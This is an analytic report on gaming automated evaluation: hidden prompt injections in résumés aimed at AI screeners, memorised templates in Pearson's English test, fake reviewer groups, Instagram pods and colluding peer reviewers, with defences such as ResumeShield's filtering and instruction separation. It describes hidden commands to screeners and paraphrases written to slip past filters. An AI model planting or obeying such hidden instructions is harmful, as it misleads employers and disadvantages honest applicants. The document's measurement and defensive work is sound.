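The estimates for flagged résumés add up to about 724 real cases, or 1.2% of the 62,029 résumés. Without the correction, the count would have been 878, or 1.4%. The rule-based detector's false alarms included decorative lettering and fragments of watermarks. The image-based detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden. Overall precision was 86% for the rule-based detector and 93% for the image-based one.

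Sampling error changes the estimate of 724 real cases only slightly. Another sample of 100 from the 276 might have contained somewhat more or fewer real cases, and a few of the 517 may be innocent. Allowing for both, the detectors found between about 690 and 745 real cases.

The résumés that neither detector flagged are a much bigger source of doubt. If a share m of them contain hidden text, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 is

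(1 − m)¹⁰⁰.

If the miss rate m is 3%, the chance that a sample of 100 contains no missed cases is about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample of 100 therefore rules out miss rates much above 3%, but not 3% itself. A 3% miss rate would mean roughly 1,800 undetected cases among the 61,151, raising the total to about 2,500 and the true rate to 4.1%. The sample is therefore consistent with the two detectors having a combined recall anywhere from less than 30% to nearly 100%.

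The overlap between the detectors suggests a far lower number of misses. The rule-based detector caught 517 (93%) of the 558 real cases that the image-based detector caught. If it did equally well on the cases the image-based detector missed, the 166 it found there are 93% of those cases, and both detectors missed only about 13. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

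The calculation assumes that the two detectors miss cases independently, which is doubtful because both work from the text that software extracts from the PDF. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, describes an applicant who hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot. Code hidden that way would probably escape both detectors. It would probably escape the hand check too, because the reviewers compared the same extracted text with the page. The estimate of 13 is therefore best treated as a minimum.

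Zhang and colleagues call their headline rate of 1% a conservative lower bound, but that is true only if the rule-based detector missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. In the 62,029 résumés, it wrongly flagged about 110 and missed 41 that the image-based detector caught. For the claim to hold, both detectors must have missed at least 70 more. That is quite possible, but the study doesn't establish it. If 86% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct in both sets, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés used the trick, or 0.9% of the total.

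An operator repeating this exercise should spend more of the checks on unflagged résumés. The researchers checked 285 flagged résumés and only 100 unflagged ones, although nearly all the uncertainty was in the unflagged group. When n checks find no misses, the highest plausible miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. Three hundred clean checks would have lowered the limit to 1%, or about 600 résumés, and 3,000 would have lowered it to 0.1%, or about 60. These checks are slow because the reviewer has to compare the whole text with the whole page. The operator can also plant hidden text in test résumés and see how many the detector catches. This takes less work, but it measures recall only for tricks the operator already knows about.

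Comparisons between groups of applicants need more caution than the overall rate. In the Applicant Match set, the detector flagged 1.26% of people with a master's degree, 1.07% of those with a bachelor's, and 0.56% of those with a PhD, though the PhD figure represents only seven flagged résumés. The study doesn't report precision for each group, so gaps of this size could be explained by a résumé template that triggers false alarms and is more popular in one group.

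### A falling rate and a rising number

The Duke University announcement describes a fast-growing practice and reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same months, the share of Applicant Match résumés that the detector flagged fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Both can be true because the number of flagged résumés depends on the total as well as the rate. If flagged résumés rose sevenfold while the rate fell by a third, the total must have grown to about 10.5 times its original size. For example, 10,000 résumés at 1.5% gives 150 flagged résumés, and 105,000 at 1.0% gives 1,050.

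Some of that growth may come from hireEZ gaining customers. The sevenfold rise helps in planning for the number of suspicious résumés reviewers will have to handle, but it doesn't show that any given applicant has become more likely to hide text.

In the tracking-system set, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. According to the study's abstract, prevalence "has increased noticeably over the past one to two years", which fits the rise in 2024 but not the fall that followed.

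Small samples and false alarms can both distort a trend. At a rate of 1%, a monthly sample of 5,000 contains about 50 flagged résumés, but chance alone can move that number to 36 or 64, so a change from one month to the next means very little. False alarms make a fall look smaller than it is, because they stay at about the same rate as real cases become rarer. The rule-based detector wrongly flagged about 0.18% of clean résumés in the checked sample. If that rate held throughout, the true drop was from about 1.0% to 0.5%, rather than from 1.2% to 0.67%.

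Zhang and colleagues think that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that applicants then became more cautious as employers learned about it, but they tested neither idea. Some applicants may instead have switched to methods the detector doesn't catch. The rate would also fall if honest applicants sent out more résumés, even if nobody stopped hiding text. Applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI tools (Paoli, 2025, *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters*).

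### Why a survey found 41%

Greenhouse, another company that sells hiring software, published a much higher figure. Its *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reports that 41% of 1,200 American job-seekers surveyed "admit to using prompt injections", and that 52% of the rest were considering it. But according to The Star, Greenhouse estimated that only 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick.

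Part of the gap arises because the survey counts people while the other figures count résumés. Someone who hid text once and sent fifty ordinary applications counts as a user in the survey but adds only one case to the résumé count. If everyone sends the same number of applications, 41% of people using the trick would produce a rate of 1.2% only if each of them hid text in about one application in 34. The Star interviewed a recent graduate who hid text in about 30 of her 90 applications. If she were typical of people who use the trick, a rate of 1.2% would mean that 3.6% of applicants had used it, and even the highest plausible rate of 4.1% would mean only 12%.

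Much of the remaining gap may come from the wording of the question. The announcement describes prompt injections as "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters", but neither it nor the public page for Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) includes the question itself. Greenhouse offers the full report to readers who fill in a form. If respondents saw only the term "prompt injection", some may have thought it meant typing a prompt into a chatbot to improve a résumé. In the same survey, 74% of job-seekers said they used AI. If a little over half of them misread the question, that would be enough to produce the 41% figure.

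Another result suggests that some questions were broad. Greenhouse reports that 36% of job-seekers had used AI to alter their "appearance, voice, or background" in video interviews, which could include people who had only blurred the room behind them. When a behaviour is rare, mistaken answers can easily outnumber concealed ones, because far more people could wrongly say yes than could hide what they did. The 41% figure could therefore be too high, even though surveys about cheating usually give figures that are too low because people hide what they did. Sampling error is only about three percentage points, so it can't explain the gap.

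Greenhouse also has a commercial reason to publicise a high figure, because it sells Real Talent, a product that detects spam and fraud in applications, and the survey announcement recommends identity checks. The 41% could still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to check the exact question and how the company found its respondents before relying on the number. The announcement gives the sample sizes and countries but not how the company recruited respondents.

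hireEZ's publicity also gave a higher figure than its research. When it launched a product for detecting manipulated résumés in November 2025, hireEZ said that internal tests had found hidden content in 3% to 5% of résumés. TechIntelPro's *hireEZ Launches ResumeSense AI to Combat Deceptive Resumes* (2025) describes the product as an addition to Applicant Match, the source of one of the study's two sets. The study's 4.1% ceiling falls inside that range, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. But the publicity doesn't explain what counted as hidden content or whether anyone removed the false alarms.

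ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, has reported finding hidden text in roughly 10% of résumés. Its head of data science, Max Leaming, said in an interview for *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) that this rate applied to résumés the company had scanned with its new AI system, and that the share of all its résumés was probably in single digits. The company counted hidden text, while the study's detectors also had to judge whether someone meant to influence the screening.

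Some of the survey's other answers fit a low rate well. Greenhouse found that 22% of hiring managers had caught an applicant hiding prompts in a résumé. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who closely inspects 25 has a 22% chance of finding at least one. The survey and the résumé study differ on who uses the trick. Paoli reports that 65% of job-seekers in IT admitted to it, far above the average of 41%. In the Applicant Match set, the detector flagged 1.26% of résumés from the technology industry, barely more than the 1.19% for the whole set.

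### Whether it works, and where applicants get the idea

The résumé study can't show whether hidden text gets anyone an interview. The résumés came without employers' decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the tricks on live systems to avoid harming real applicants.

The graduate's own results don't establish that hidden text works. Her first 60 applications, without it, led to one interview, and the next 30 or so, with it, led to six. Chance alone would produce a split that favourable only about once in 200 times, but if several hundred people tried a worthless trick, a few of them would get results that good by luck. She also sent the second batch later, when more employers may have been hiring.

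A London consultant who spoke to The Star got five job interviews within days of adding hidden instructions, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding them. The recruiting consultant Mike Peditto told Dodds that he couldn't think of a legitimate tracking system that the trick would fool. Leaming thought the trick had a reasonable chance of working two years earlier but a very slim one now. Neither Peditto nor Leaming cited a test, and recruiters have an interest in discouraging the practice.

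The study also didn't test whether applicants learned the trick from one another, though there is anecdotal evidence that some did. A 23-year-old engineering applicant told The Star that he saw the idea on TikTok and immediately added it to his résumé. The graduate heard about it on social media, then asked ChatGPT to write the hidden text. Tianlong Chen, the former hireEZ scientist, told Duke University about instructional videos and free templates, and said some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. Leaming told Dodds that recruiters or services that send out résumés might add the text themselves. A count of résumés with hidden text may therefore include applicants who never chose to use the trick.

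The timing is also inconclusive. Steady word of mouth would keep awareness of the trick rising, but the share of résumés with hidden text rose in 2024 and then fell back. Awareness could have kept growing while use declined, since many applicants may have heard of the trick and decided against it. A better test for copying would be to check whether applicants with no other connection hid the same words.

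## Detecting shared templates and coordinated groups

When strangers submit the same unusual passage, they probably got it from the same source. Pearson has used this inference since 2022 to detect memorised templates in its English test, PTE Academic. It has published enough to show how the detector works, how often it errs and how coaches responded.

### The templates in Pearson's test

The test draws on too many essay questions for anyone to memorise an answer to each, so some candidates memorise a template instead. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes templates full of the advanced vocabulary, linking phrases and varied sentences that readers expect of good writing. Forums, influencers and test-preparation companies promote these templates online as a sure way to get a high score.

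Hughes and Clesham quote research by Knoch and colleagues, who concluded that Australia's demanding requirements for permanent residency encourage people to try any strategy they think will work, whether or not it improves their English. Following coaches' advice, a few candidates decided before the test which colours and numbers they would mention when describing a picture, whatever it showed, but their answers didn't score especially well.

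Pearson's content gatekeeper, a set of rules that gives zero to off-topic answers, caught the crudest templates. Later templates were vague enough to suit almost any topic, and a human rater who reads one such essay has little reason to suspect it. Suppose one candidate in 500 uses a given template. A rater who marks 100 essays a day will see it about once a week, while software that compares 50,000 essays will find about 100 copies. Samant and colleagues report that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time and recognise it only after reading nearly the same words several times.

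### How the detector works

The detector needs a library of known templates. To build the essay library, Pearson's software compared many answers and extracted recurring passages. Researchers then removed ordinary phrases that any organised essay might contain. For spoken answers, people built the library by hand. Candidates often combine parts of several templates, so the essay library stores short sections as well as whole texts.

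The detector checks an essay by sliding a window a few words wide along the text and comparing each run of words with the library. It allows approximate matches, measured by Levenshtein distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another), so changing a word here and there doesn't hide a template. It also compares the essay with the question, because text copied from the question adds nothing to the answer.

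The detector then calculates six figures, which are counts and percentages of the words left over after each kind of matching. One of them is

authentic share = words that match neither a template nor the question ÷ all words.

If a 250-word essay takes 150 words from a template and another 30 from the question, its authentic share is 28%. If a candidate borrows only a 20-word opening and repeats 10 words of the question in an essay of the same length, the authentic share is 88%.

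A statistical model trained on human labels combines the six figures into a single gaming score. When Pearson introduced the system in 2022, an answer with a gaming score above a chosen threshold automatically got zero marks. Samant and colleagues decided against a model that learns directly from the words of the essays, because such a model would tend to memorise the templates in its training data and miss new ones. With their design, Pearson can add a template to the library without retraining the model.

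### How accurate it is

The published experiment used 319 essays, which experts had labelled as having little or no template text, some, or a significant amount. The detector had to separate the essays with a significant amount from the rest. The researchers trained it on 213 essays and tested it on the remaining 106. It caught 32 of the 55 heavily templated essays, a recall of 58%, and flagged none of the other 51. Some of the essays it missed contained less template text than the ones it caught, and others used templates that weren't in the library.

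The experts' labels are themselves uncertain. In a related exercise, two raters judged 4,000 essays for templates and agreed on 77.25% of them. But each rater said yes to about 71% of the essays, so they would have agreed on 59% even if they had handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7725 − 0.5897) ÷ (1 − 0.5897) ≈ 0.446.

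The raters' agreement was therefore less than halfway from chance to perfect. Pearson deleted the original three-level labels under its data retention policy, so no equivalent figure exists for the 319 essays.

The detector raised no false alarms among 51 essays, but by the 3 ÷ n rule from the résumé study, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.9%. How much that matters depends on how many candidates use templates. The table assumes 58% recall and the full 5.9% false-alarm rate.

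| Candidates who use templates heavily | Users caught, per 1,000 candidates | Others wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 291 | 29 | 91% |
| 10% | 58 | 53 | 52% |
| 2% | 12 | 58 | 17% |

About half the test essays were heavily templated, so the top row approximates the experiment's conditions. If only 10% of real candidates use templates heavily, almost half the people the detector flags could be innocent.

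A larger validation by Hughes and Clesham suggests a lower rate of false alarms. The two human raters agreed on 1,530 of the randomly selected essays, and the system flagged 16 of these that neither rater had flagged. They report this as 1.04%, but the 1,530 include essays that both raters considered gamed, so the rate among honest essays must be higher. If two thirds were honest, the rate would be about 1.6%, and precision in the middle row would rise from 52% to about 80%. The system flagged none of the spoken answers that both raters had passed.

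Pearson then reviewed the 16 essays, found significant template text in all of them, and concluded that none was a false alarm. That is reassuring about those essays, but because Pearson reviewed only disputed flags, the review could not have raised the count of false alarms. The validation also left out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, where borderline cases are most likely.

### Adding human raters

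Raters disagree so often about borderline answers that Pearson set the automatic threshold high and accepted that some gamed answers would pass. In 2024 it added human review to catch more of them. The review began with two tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture, on 4 November according to *LATEST UPDATE*, a notice from Western Overseas, an agency for people going abroad. A human rater now scores the content alongside the machine, with a note on whether the detector found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If the two scores differ, a senior rater decides.

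Pearson tested the combined scoring on 998 people. Their speaking scores correlated at 0.95 with those from the automatic system alone, so the change made little difference to most candidates. But a correlation across all candidates is a poor measure of how scores changed for a minority who use templates. The raters also couldn't see the detector's notes, so the trial didn't test whether a note reporting significant evidence of gaming makes raters too ready to agree with it. An operator could test this by hiding the note from a random half of its raters.

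From 7 August 2025, Pearson extended human review to seven of the test's 22 question types, including the essay and two new speaking tasks (Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* lists them all). Pearson (2025) said the purpose was to detect copied or unoriginal responses. Humans still don't mark pronunciation or fluency, which Pearson's *Updates to PTE Academic* presents as a protection against judging people by their accents. Sarah Hughes, who co-wrote both of Pearson's papers on the detector, said at a Pearson event in November 2026 that AI should only be used where it makes a test stronger (Martin, 2026, *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital*).

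### Why detection fades after each release

Over several months, Samant and colleagues tracked the share of answers the detector flagged. It jumped with each new release and then declined until the next. Pearson removed the percentages and dates from the published graph, so outsiders can't tell how quickly each release lost its effect.

If the share of candidates flagged for using templates falls, fewer candidates may be using them, or the detector may be missing more of those who do. If 10% of candidates use templates and the detector catches 58% of those users, it flags 5.8% of all candidates, ignoring false alarms. If that figure falls to 2.9%, half the users may have stopped, or half may have switched to templates that aren't in the library.

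Pearson concluded that candidates had switched to new templates. Its researchers found new templates in recent answers, and people on forums and social media were saying that Pearson had changed the algorithm and banned templates. The jump after each release also supports this explanation, since expanding the library would have turned up little if candidates had given up templates. But some of the jump may come from old templates that Pearson had missed. An operator can check by running the new library on saved answers from earlier months. If the newly listed templates became common only after the previous release, candidates probably adopted them in response to it.

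Pearson now searches the web for new templates and regularly compares recent answers with one another. This shortens the decline but can't prevent it, because a passage has to recur before the comparison can find it, so the first people to use a new template are likely to go undetected.

The advice has also changed. According to Samant and colleagues, online videos increasingly tell candidates that a template alone won't get a high score, and that they must address the question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes. Following that advice takes some English, so it moves coaching towards what the test is meant to measure. E2 Language's *PTE in 2026* advertises "flexible frameworks, not rigid scripts" and says human review makes templates even more obsolete. E2 sells PTE courses and is one of Pearson's preparation partners, so it has reasons to say this.

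Coaches' public advice is weak evidence of what candidates do. A coach can recommend original writing in a video and still sell templates privately, and a "framework" could be a template with larger blanks to fill in. Evaluators could get better evidence by measuring the share of authentic essays in a random sample, updating their library of known templates before each comparison.

### Groups of reviewers

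Template matching finds people who submit similar text. Fake reviewers can write different text and still work together, so researchers also look for people who repeatedly post in the same places.

*Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) describes three Amazon accounts that each gave five stars to the same three products within four days and had reviewed nothing else. Each account looked genuine on its own. Their reviews didn't resemble one another, and most had received only favourable votes for helpfulness.

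To find such groups, the researchers searched 109,518 reviews by 53,469 reviewers for sets of two or more accounts that had reviewed at least three of the same products, and found 7,052. Eight employees of online shopping companies independently judged 2,431 of these sets over about eight weeks. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79, but this kappa is a version for several raters and isn't strictly comparable with Pearson's 0.446. Mukherjee and colleagues think groups are easier to judge than single reviews because the judges can compare the members' behaviour.

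By majority opinion, 62% of the groups were not fake. Most sets of people who had reviewed the same three products had simply bought similar things. The researchers therefore measured eight further signs:

- how close together the reviews appeared
- how far the group's ratings departed from other people's
- how similar the members' reviews were to one another
- how much each member reused their own text
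- how soon after a product's first review the group posted
- what share of the product's reviewers belonged to the group
- how many members it had
- how many products they had reviewed together

Similarity between members' reviews was the best signal for telling fake groups from innocent ones. The researchers also built a ranking method that scores groups, members and products for suspicion, using each score to update the others. If suspicious groups reviewed a product, its score rises, which then raises the scores of its reviewers and of the other groups they belong to. The method repeats these steps until the scores settle. It outperformed the standard methods they compared it with.

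The evidence is partly circular. The researchers gave the judges an optional list of warning signs, such as reviews posted close together, and then found that similar signs predicted the judges' verdicts. The results therefore show how well the method reproduces expert opinion, but not how often the experts were right. The method would also miss strangers who review only one product together, because it relies on groups that work together repeatedly.

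### Pods on Instagram

A pod is a group of people who agree to like or comment on one another's posts so that a platform's ranking system will show them to more users. In *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) studied 432 Instagram pods organised on the messaging service Telegram, collecting 1.8 million posts by 111,455 users. Members have to interact with others' posts before getting help with their own, and bots often enforce this rule. More than half the pods had fewer than 350 members, but the few with over 10,000 accounted for nearly 40% of the posts.

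Earlier detectors caught automated likes by looking for accounts that acted at almost the same moment, but pod members are real people who act by hand and also use Instagram normally. Weerasinghe and colleagues trained a classifier on the number of likes and comments a post received and on the comments' timing and content. Pod members, who were strangers obliged to write something, tended to leave generic praise, while ordinary comments were more conversational.

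The classifier's AUC was 0.91 for pods that exchanged only likes and 0.94 for those that also exchanged comments. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random pod post higher than a random ordinary one. For pods that also exchanged comments, the classifier caught 87% of pod posts and wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary posts. If 1% of a platform's posts came from such pods, only about 6% of the flagged posts would be pod posts. The classifier could help select posts for closer inspection, but its flags couldn't justify automatic penalties.

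The detector's errors also show how pods could avoid it. It missed pod posts that attracted little generic praise. Some pods involved in its errors required comments to address the caption or reach a minimum length, which makes members' comments look ordinary.

Pods seemed to work. After people began using them, 70% saw comments at least double on posts that the classifier judged they had not shared with a pod. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish the cause without a randomised experiment. People who join pods may also be working harder to gain followers in other ways, and the classifier may have mistaken some pod posts for ordinary ones.

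### Ranking who responds most to an incentive

The methods for finding fake reviewers and pods look for connections between people. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, instead ask which participants bend their reports the most. Their main example is American health insurers, which receive more government money when they report more illness among their customers. The model gives each insurer a deterrence parameter λ, which is higher for insurers that are less willing to game. An insurer whose customers have a true illness rate d* reports the rate d that maximises

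R(d) − λ × c(d − d*),

where R is the reward for reporting d and c is the cost of exaggerating.

In one of the paper's examples, the reward equals d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so an insurer adds 1 ÷ 2λ to the true rate. Insurer A's customers are healthy, with a true rate of 5%, and its λ is 10, so it reports 10%. Insurer B's customers are sicker, with a true rate of 12%, and its λ is 30, so it reports 13.7%. A exaggerates three times as much as B, even though B reports more illness.

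Nobody can calculate λ from one insurer's reports, because the true rate is unknown. Chang and colleagues prove that one can still rank insurers by estimating what each would have reported about the same customers. For A's customers, A reports 10% and B would have reported 6.7%, so A ranks as the worse offender. In practice, the method estimates these hypothetical reports by comparing customers with similar characteristics.

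In simulations with 20 participants serving very different populations, auditing the seven that ranked highest caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, while a detector that looked for unusual records caught 52%. The ranking's advantage disappeared when the populations were alike.

The evidence from real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues ranked American states by how readily doctors and hospitals diagnosed diabetes in 37,893 Medicare patients, and compared the ranking with 104 facts about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, as the researchers expected, but only one was statistically significant. With 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five significant correlations.

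An exam operator could use the same method to rank coaching schools by how much their pupils' scores exceed those of similar candidates elsewhere. But the model counts every unexplained difference as gaming, so a school that teaches better English could rank as high as one that sells templates. Chang and colleagues warn about this problem in health care, where differences in the quality of care could explain the diagnoses. They recommend running such a system for a while without acting on its results.

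### What recent work adds

Methods for detecting fake reviewers have moved from fixed measures to models that learn from a changing network of accounts. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) argues that hand-made measures fail when fraudsters change tactics and depend heavily on the settings a researcher chooses. Pearson's falling detection rates show the same weakness in a fixed library. A model that adapts can follow these changes, but it still requires some way to establish which groups are fake.

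Large conferences ask peer reviewers to bid on the papers they want to review, and software assigns papers using those bids and each reviewer's expertise. In July 2026 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported evidence that reviewers for its next conference had coordinated their bids to review one another's papers. It then barred pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers, and warned that confirmed offenders could have their papers rejected or be banned for several years.

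Checking every possible group of reviewers is impossible, since even 140 people can form more than 10⁴² groups. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) narrows the search by grouping reviewers with similar research interests or affiliations. It then tests whether each group's scores differ from what the organisers would expect, and removes members one at a time to isolate the colluders. The first step finds people who could easily collude, but honest colleagues also share interests and affiliations, so the later steps are needed to tell them apart.

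*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same conference with honest and with colluding reviewers. Language models played 140 reviewers, with profiles based on real researchers, and bid on 100 invented papers. The colluders formed rings of two or three reviewers in similar fields. Collusion raised the share of target papers that reached at least one friendly reviewer from under 30% to over 70%, and colluders scored those papers about two points higher out of ten than honest reviewers did. The overall ranking of papers changed only slightly, so organisers who watched only the ranking would probably have missed the rings.

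In a version of the simulation with 18 colluders, a detector that searched for tightly connected groups flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers, including 16 colluders. Flagging 89 reviewers at random would have caught about 11. Another detector, which looked only at the strongest bids, flagged about four reviewers. About three were colluders, so it missed the other 15. The simulation tested the detectors on only one set of papers and reviewers, and real colluders may behave differently from language models. But unlike with real data, the researchers knew exactly who was colluding.

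### Common cause or common plan

Honest reviewers and colluders looked alike in that simulation because both bid for papers in their own field. The same problem arises wherever people share a teacher, a textbook or a chatbot. Pupils in one class may organise their essays the same way, and applicants who use the same chatbot may send similar cover letters, without knowing that others have done the same. Even identical hidden text in two résumés may come from a template that both applicants downloaded. In all these cases the similarity has a common cause, but it is not coordination unless the people agreed to act together.

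A suitable comparison group removes many false suspicions. Suppose a site has 50,000 reviewers, of whom 500 are fans of one brand. Each fan has a 50% chance of reviewing each of the brand's three products, and nobody else reviews them. Each product then gets about 250 reviews, or one from every 200 reviewers. If all the site's reviewers chose products independently at that rate, the expected number reviewing all three would be about 0.006. But about 62 fans will review all three without ever having been in contact. A detector should therefore compare suspected groups with other fans of the brand, just as an exam operator should compare a class with other classes that used the same textbook.

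An operator can also look for the source of the similarity. It could give an essay question to popular chatbots many times, compare their answers with candidates' essays and remove the shared phrases, much as Pearson's detector removes words copied from the question. If two essays are no longer similar after this, the operator need not assume that the writers worked together, though either may still have gamed the test by memorising or copying the chatbot's text.

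Thirty pupils may use the same opening sentence because they had the same teacher. Timing and mutual help are better signs of a plan than shared wording, but they can have innocent explanations too. A class with a shared deadline will submit its work on the same evening, and friends often comment on one another's posts. The evidence is stronger when people with no visible connection do these things repeatedly, such as a florist and a car dealer in different countries who keep commenting on each other's posts within minutes.

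An experiment may settle cases that observation can't. An exam operator can change the question for a random half of candidates. People who learned a method should change most of their words, while people reciting a template will change only what goes in the gaps. A social network could briefly keep a random selection of posts out of its feed. Ordinary comments on those posts should drop, but pod members should still arrive because they follow links from Telegram. Friends who send one another links would produce the same pattern, so the network would also need to check whether the commenters otherwise know each other.

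The most direct evidence of coordination is the messages in which members arrange it. Weerasinghe and colleagues knew which posts came from pods because members had posted the links in Telegram groups, many of which anyone could find through a web search. Researchers studying Amazon's fake reviews similarly started from the Facebook groups where merchants recruited reviewers. An operator that finds such a group doesn't have to infer an agreement from behaviour, but still has to check that each member took part.

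False alarms also come in batches when they share a cause. If a popular teacher gives 300 pupils a harmless outline, and Pearson's software adds it to the library because it recurs so often, all 300 could be flagged at once. The test on 51 honest essays would probably have included none of these pupils, and the upper limit of 5.9% assumes that errors are independent. An operator should therefore test the detector on whole schools that weren't used to build it, and report false alarms by school and first language. When many flags share one source, a reviewer should examine it before marking anyone down.

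How much proof an operator needs depends on what it intends to do. Pearson can discount memorised passages without knowing whether the candidates ever met, because the passages reveal little about their English either way. A conference that bans reviewers for collusion is accusing them of making an agreement, and similar bids can't prove that they made one.

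## Redesigning the score so that tricks pay less

An operator can change the scorer without proving that anyone cheated. The change also affects people the operator never identifies, whereas human review and penalties affect only the people a detector flags. An operator would normally start with changes that don't disadvantage honest people, and later make those that need experiments or new data.

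### Keeping out what no human reader would see

Hidden text is the best place to start, because an honest applicant loses nothing when software ignores words nobody can see. Some screening programs accidentally include it. They extract all the text in a file, visible or not, and paste it after the employer's instructions with nothing to mark where the résumé begins.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tests two remedies. Filtering keeps only the text that a browser would display, turns disguised characters back into ordinary ones, and then deletes phrases that look like orders to the evaluator. Separation puts the résumé inside a marked block, and the employer instructs the model to assess its contents but never obey them. The software also deletes any copy of the block's markers from the résumé so that an applicant can't close the block early.

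The benchmark has 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contain a command to the screener. Barach used eight techniques to hide most of the commands and left the rest in plain view. Half the commands use well-known wording, and half paraphrase it to get past the filter. An attack counts as successful if the screener follows the command, raises the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moves the applicant into the top category.

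| Defence | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting suspicious phrases | 61.1% |
| Keeping only displayed text | 33.3% |
| All three filtering steps | 16.7% |
| Separation alone | 0% |

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the screener was a simple program, not a real language model. Barach wrote it to obey commands outside the block and ignore commands inside it, so separation could not fail. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to respect the block only some of the time. An operator can measure how often its own model does so by giving it the same résumés with and without a command and comparing the scores. The 16.7% also comes from the simulated screener, but it illustrates a real weakness, that filters miss wording their designers didn't foresee.

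Separation also does nothing about the most common hidden text in applications, which Zhang and colleagues found to be ordinary professional content, such as a list of skills. A model that correctly treats such a list as material to assess will still give credit for it. Keeping only the displayed text removes the list, so this step may matter more than separation for a résumé screener, even if the benchmark suggests otherwise. Barach's software doesn't yet handle PDFs, but an operator could convert each page to an image for the model to read, which would bring its input much closer to what a recruiter sees.

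Both remedies are fast enough to apply to every résumé, since the software takes less than half a millisecond per document. Neither can deal with a false claim in the visible text, which the employer has to check another way.

### Training the scorer on gamed answers

If a gamed answer is visible but plainly wrong, the operator can add examples of it to the scorer's training data. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests this on ACTA, a program that marks short answers in medical exams. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis. ACTA compares each new answer with answers that humans have already marked, and gives it the same mark as the most similar one if the two are close enough.

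The researchers had 36,735 real answers to 71 questions. They generated three kinds of answer that a student who didn't know the diagnosis might try: words copied from the question, a chatbot's summary of the case, and a list of the right diagnosis and plausible wrong ones. The exam's rules count such a list as wrong. The table shows how often ACTA accepted each kind.

| Gamed answer | Before training | After training on all three kinds | After training on the other two kinds |
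|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Right and wrong diagnoses together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training ACTA on examples of all three kinds of gaming cut the success rate of listing several diagnoses by about 90%, and ACTA still marked real answers about as accurately as before. The last column matters more to an operator who expects new tricks. Training on examples of other kinds of gaming protected ACTA well against summaries and lists, but not at all against copied words. Examples of the most successful tricks gave the most protection, so an operator with limited time should collect those first.

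These answers are simulated, and real students may copy more cleverly than a program that picks words at random. The trained scorer was tested on only about 175 lists and accepted roughly seven, so the 4.1% is imprecise. An operator that has saved real gamed answers, as Pearson has, should train on those and check the new scorer on honest answers from different groups, because Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues warn that this kind of training could penalise unusual but legitimate English.

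Replacing the scorer with a language model does not fully solve the problem. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to mark 100 answers of each kind, it accepted only 1% of the lists but 11% of the answers made of copied words, nearly twice ACTA's rate before training.

### Putting less weight on what is cheap to fake

A linking phrase or an open-source contribution carries some information about the person, but less once people start producing it for the score. It isn't wrong in the way that a copied question is, but the operator has to decide how much weight it still deserves.

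Suppose a testing company estimates candidates' English from two measures. Measure A comes from an essay, which candidates can prepare for with tricks, and measure B from an unscripted conversation, which they can't fake. True skill has a standard deviation of 1. Without gaming, A typically misses a candidate's true skill by 0.5 and B by 1, so A is the better measure. The score is a × A + b × B, and each candidate inflates A by

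1.25 × a × g,

where g is the candidate's ability to game. Candidates inflate A more when it counts for more. The operator can subtract the average inflation from everybody, so gaming would do no harm to accuracy if all candidates were equally good at it. The harm comes from differences in g, which here has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to skill. The average squared error of the score is then

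(1 − a − b)² + 0.25a² + b² + 1.5625a⁴.

The last term is the damage from gaming. It rises with the fourth power of the weight a, because a higher weight makes candidates inflate A more and makes each point of inflation count for more. Halving the weight therefore removes fifteen sixteenths of the damage.

| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error without gaming | Error with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
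| Fitted to honest data | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Ignores A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Refitted until the weights settle | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Best once people respond | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The best rule here gives less weight to A, the measure that people can fake, and more to B. Dropping A entirely is the worst choice, though it is the intuitive one, because A still provides some information about skill even when people game it.

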